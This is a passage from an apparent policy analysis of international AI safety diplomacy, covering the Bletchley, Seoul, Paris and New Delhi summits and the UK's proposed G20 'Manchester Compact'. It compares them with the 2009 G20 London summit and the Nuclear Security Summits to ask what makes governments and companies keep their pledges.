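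Whether rivals can share a safety measure also depends on how complicated it is. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple measures needed little trust, but more complex ones required engineers to work closely together, and each side risked revealing how its weapons worked. For AI, scientists could explain a red line or the design of a test at a conference, as their predecessors explained the sealed detectors. Showing that a particular model had passed the test would require letting the other side's experts examine the model.

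## Summits: from Bletchley Park to the G20

Only governments can commit their countries to the red lines that scientists explain to one another. Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, starting with Britain's at Bletchley Park. Britain wants a firmer agreement in 2027, when it leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

### A wartime address

Sunak's government announced the venue in August 2023. Sunak said that Britain had long been home to transformative technologies and there was no better place for the meeting. Bletchley Park (2023), which is now a museum, called itself "the perfect setting" in a statement on the opening day. It argued that the codebreakers had helped to shape the outcome of the war and that the summit would shape the future of AI through collaboration. The organisers displayed an Enigma machine and rare fragments of Colossus in temporary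 buildings put up for the delegates.

Holding the summit at Bletchley Park supported a British claim to lead on AI, since Britain had been present at the birth of computing. The setting also recalled a time when clever people worked together to solve a technical problem that had looked hopeless. The Star reported before the summit that Christopher Smith, the historian of the wartime agency, saw a striking "technological optimism" at Bletchley. Sunak probably hoped to borrow that optimism.

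The AI summit at Bletchley Park borrowed nothing from the way the wartime codebreaking agency operated. The codebreakers worked in secret for years for one government, while the summit's delegates represented 28 governments and met for two days with the world's press present. The summit's results are therefore not evidence for or against the agency as a model for research.

Bletchley Park had one connection with the subject that the publicity barely used. The museum's statement lists Jack Good among the codebreakers who later wrote about intelligent machines. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. AISI's letter to Burnham, 61 years later, was largely about the same prospect.

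### What 28 countries signed

About 100 politicians, executives and researchers attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. They included the US vice president, Kamala Harris, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Elon Musk. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other leader of a G7 country to join Sunak. China sent a vice-minister of science, although Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, had urged him to withdraw the invitation.

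Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop their own policies in response, and support a network of scientific research, all without set dates, and to meet again in 2024. The declaration did not require anyone to test a model, nor did it set a level of danger at which a developer should stop. Its main achievement was that the United States and China endorsed the same warning.

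On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was more specific than the declaration but still voluntary, and some developers did not keep to it.

The summit's most lasting product was Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which the governments commissioned separately from the declaration.

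### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and widened the agenda beyond safety to innovation and inclusion. Companies still made the most specific promises of the series there. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit. Each would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

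The deadline had a visible effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. Several other signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The companies also chose their own thresholds, which made it much harder for outsiders to judge whether a framework was strict enough than to check that it existed.

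France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused it mostly on investment, jobs, public-interest uses and the environment. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

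India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and economic growth. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration. The companies' new commitments covered data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. The United States endorsed the declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

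| Summit | Official name | Signatories of the widest text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

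The number of signatories tripled in just over two years, while catastrophic risk faded from the texts. The series has no permanent staff, so each host could choose a new name and agenda, and nobody was responsible for following up on the previous summit's promises. The next meeting is due in Geneva in 2027.

### The case for meeting anyway

Defenders of the summits say critics pay too much attention to the declarations. A summit gives ministers a deadline for having something to announce, and it introduces officials who will have to deal with each other in an emergency. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had followed by the end of 2024. In Seoul, governments agreed to link such bodies in an international network, whose members have since run joint tests of AI models.

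Some of this would probably have happened without a summit. Sunak's taskforce was already several months old in November 2023, and the American government had been preparing its own measures. But it seems very unlikely that so many countries would have set up similar bodies so quickly without a meeting that made them compare what they were doing. These institutes can also stay useful for years after the declaration is forgotten.

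The defence is weaker for Paris and New Delhi, where safety was a minor theme. The contacts did not stop the White House from asking companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI. They did not keep safety in favour either, since the American and British institutes and the international network have all dropped the word from their names.

### Four appeals in three months

By autumn 2026, several governments had concluded that the summit series was not enough. Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI during the UN General Assembly in September. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported that more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The day after the launch, Burnham told the assembly that Britain would seek global principles and standards for AI through the G20.

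On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call put safety back at the centre of a diplomatic text, but the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test is not appropriate.

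UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, calling for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He has no means of holding governments to that deadline, which falls in the month when Burnham is to host the G20's leaders in Manchester.

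### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his plan on 30 November, on the same afternoon that he published AISI's letter. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI built on four principles. They appear in a statement by the Prime Minister's Office and, in slightly different words, in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of his session with senior MPs:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
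- **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might be embedded in the companies' laboratories.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

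AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, when the United States hands over the presidency. The leaders' summit in Manchester follows in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that AI can complete would become about eight times as long in the eleven months between the two meetings.

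Embedded experts would be the largest change, because they could watch how a company uses its models internally. The other principles are broad enough for most governments to accept without doing anything new. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) reports that he asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given how much Anthropic had redacted from METR's report. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed, but he did not say that any company had accepted them.

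Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, notes that President Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks but has called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". At home, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Britain does not need a perfect law of its own to broker a deal, but other countries may reasonably ask why they should bind their companies before Britain does.

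At the committee Burnham described Britain's part as a "convening role" and credited Sunak with founding AISI. The larger precedent is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham hopes to follow the model of Brown, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash.

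### London, April 2009

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. It became a meeting of national leaders only in November 2008, two months after the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, when President George W. Bush invited them to Washington. They left with a list of 47 measures, many of them due by 31 March 2009. Officials from all the member countries divided the work among four groups. Finance ministers met in March to settle what they could, and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, flew around the world to lobby the other leaders before they arrived in London on 2 April.

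The leaders announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, made up as follows:

| Measure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| More money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend | 500 |
| New reserve assets for the IMF's members | 250 |
| Finance for trade | 250 |
| Lending by development banks | 100 |

Each commitment had an amount and an institution to carry it out. Leaders settled some disputes on the day. France wanted the G20 to endorse a blacklist of tax havens, and China objected. President Obama helped them agree on wording that merely noted a list published by another organisation, the OECD.

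The leaders also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) by expanding a forum that had brought together regulators, mostly from G7 countries, since 1999. The G20 added the rest of its members, broadened the mandate, and kept the secretariat in Basel. Mario Draghi, then governor of Italy's central bank, was the FSB's first chairman. The FSB coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms but cannot make law. Its members review one another's progress, and it reports to the G20 on who has fallen behind. In 2011 it published a list of 29 banks that would have to hold extra capital because their failure could endanger the whole financial system.

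The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* claims too much when it calls the early summits "not merely symbolic, but decisive" and credits the London pledges with preventing a global depression. Governments had already promised or planned some of the $1.1 trillion, and central banks and national spending programmes contributed a great deal to the rescue. The money for the IMF was real, though, and the FSB is still working 17 years later. The UK government's *Appointment of Gordon Brown as the Prime Minister's Special Envoy* (2026) announced Brown's return to government work in an unpaid post dealing with global finance.

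*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to help national regulators respond when AI threatens to cause instability across borders. The FSB is an attractive model because it works through national authorities and doesn't need a treaty. But those authorities already had the power to inspect banks and order them to hold more capital, and few governments have similar powers over AI developers.

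The circumstances of 2009 are harder to reproduce than the board. Banks had already failed, trade was collapsing, and every participating government was losing money. No country wanted its rivals' banks to collapse, since the losses would spread to its own. A government that expects to lead in AI has more reason to hope others slow down first. Snower (2026), in *Towards Reconstitution of the G20*, describes the leaders' G20 as a response to systemic breakdown and thinks it now needs refounding because of tariff threats and strained alliances. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the summit in South Africa, and China, Argentina and Mexico sent representatives below head-of-government level, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*. The others adopted a declaration anyway.

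The G20 at least includes the right countries, with the United States, China and nearly all the other governments with a significant frontier developer as members. In 2019 it adopted AI principles based on the OECD's, which Tech Policy Press' *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* describes as non-binding. Later presidencies repeated their language. A Manchester Compact that only restated Burnham's four headings could easily become another set of non-binding principles.

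### Uranium by a certain date

The Nuclear Security Summits addressed nuclear terrorism, which had not yet happened. In April 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might steal or buy the material for a nuclear bomb, and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders or representatives of 47 countries met in Washington a year later, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Any lessons for AI are inferences from the summits' record.

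As at most summits, the leaders issued a communiqué that everyone could accept, and it was vague. The unusual part was what each country brought with it:

1. Every leader appointed a senior official to prepare the meeting, and the American hosts encouraged each delegation to arrive with a specific promise, which diplomats called a "house gift".
2. The leader announced the promise in front of the others. It might be to remove a stock of uranium, ratify a treaty or open a training centre.
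3. From 2012, countries that wanted to do more than the communiqué required could make a joint promise, called a "gift basket". The rest did not have to agree to it and could not block it.
4. At the next summit, about two years later, governments reported what they had done.

Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The United States offered technical and financial help, including a new research facility in Kharkiv. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. It was hard to dispute that Ukraine had kept its promise, because the uranium was gone.

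About 30 countries made 67 such promises in 2010 and had fulfilled roughly 80 percent of them by 2012, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. By NTI's count, the number of countries holding at least a kilogram of material usable in weapons fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016. Not all of this was due to the summits. The United States had been paying countries to return uranium for years, and governments may have promised what they already intended to do. But Ukraine's timing suggests that governments did act sooner to avoid facing the other leaders with nothing to report.

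The summits achieved less where governments had more to lose. They mostly left out military stocks, which make up more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable material. They also missed Obama's four-year target. In 2014, 35 of the 53 participating countries signed a joint promise to follow the IAEA's security guidelines, but Russia did not sign, and it did not attend the 2016 summit. After that summit, the leaders stopped meeting and passed their unfinished work to the IAEA and four other organisations. Progress slowed, and by 2023 the number of countries on NTI's list had fallen only to 22.

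### Features that produced results

Deadlines helped in all three settings. Officials finished their drafts before London, uranium left Ukraine before Seoul, and AI companies produced safety frameworks before Paris. In each case, a specific party had promised something that could be finished and knew how to do it. Obama's four-year goal covered the whole world but named no one except himself, and it failed. Guterres's call for a framework within a year looks more like Obama's goal than Ukraine's promise.

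Naming who made a pledge matters at least as much as setting a deadline, because people then know whom to blame if it is broken. Anyone could check which companies had published a framework by February 2025, but nobody can tell whether a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, such as Kenya or Canada, has broken it.

Having the main powers present matters less than diplomats tend to assume. Britain at Bletchley and India in New Delhi both got the United States and China to sign, but neither text required much of them. At the G20 summit in London, their presence mattered because the promises needed their money and regulators. The Nuclear Security Summits got a good deal of uranium removed from smaller countries, even without a strong common text, but could do little about the large stocks of powers unwilling to discuss them. AI is more like the large stocks, since most frontier developers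 are in two countries.

A permanent staff seems to make the most difference to what happens after a summit. The FSB has outlasted the crisis that produced it, while the work of the nuclear summits lost momentum once leaders stopped meeting. A single AI summit produced both Bengio's report, which had a secretariat and has continued to appear, and a declaration with no staff behind it. Nobody keeps a record of whether governments follow the declaration.

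On this evidence, Burnham would do better to collect pledges than to perfect the wording of his four principles. Under the transparency principle, a government could promise that by a certain month its law will require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. Anyone could check by reading the law. For independent verification, a company could promise AISI or a similar body at least four weeks with every new model before release, and the testers would know whether they had got it. Control is much harder to turn into such a pledge. Ukraine already knew how to move uranium by train, but nobody has the safety method that control requires, and setting a deadline won't produce it. A government or company could honestly promise, at most, to pay for the research, or to stop at a stated point until somebody finds a method.

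If Trump refuses a strong compact, Britain could weaken the common text until he accepts it, or it could copy the gift baskets and let a smaller group promise more. A smaller group without the United States would lack the home country of most leading developers, but the companies could still join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government did not. Companies could withdraw their promises more easily than a government could repeal a law, and the White House could press them to withdraw.

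Somebody would also have to keep the list. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the task would pass to a new host at the end of 2027 unless the leaders gave it to a standing body. AISI has the expertise, but other governments might not want a British agency to assess their progress, and the international network of institutes does not include China. Without a standing body, the record of who had kept their promises would depend on the interest of the next G20 president, due to be South Korea in 2028.
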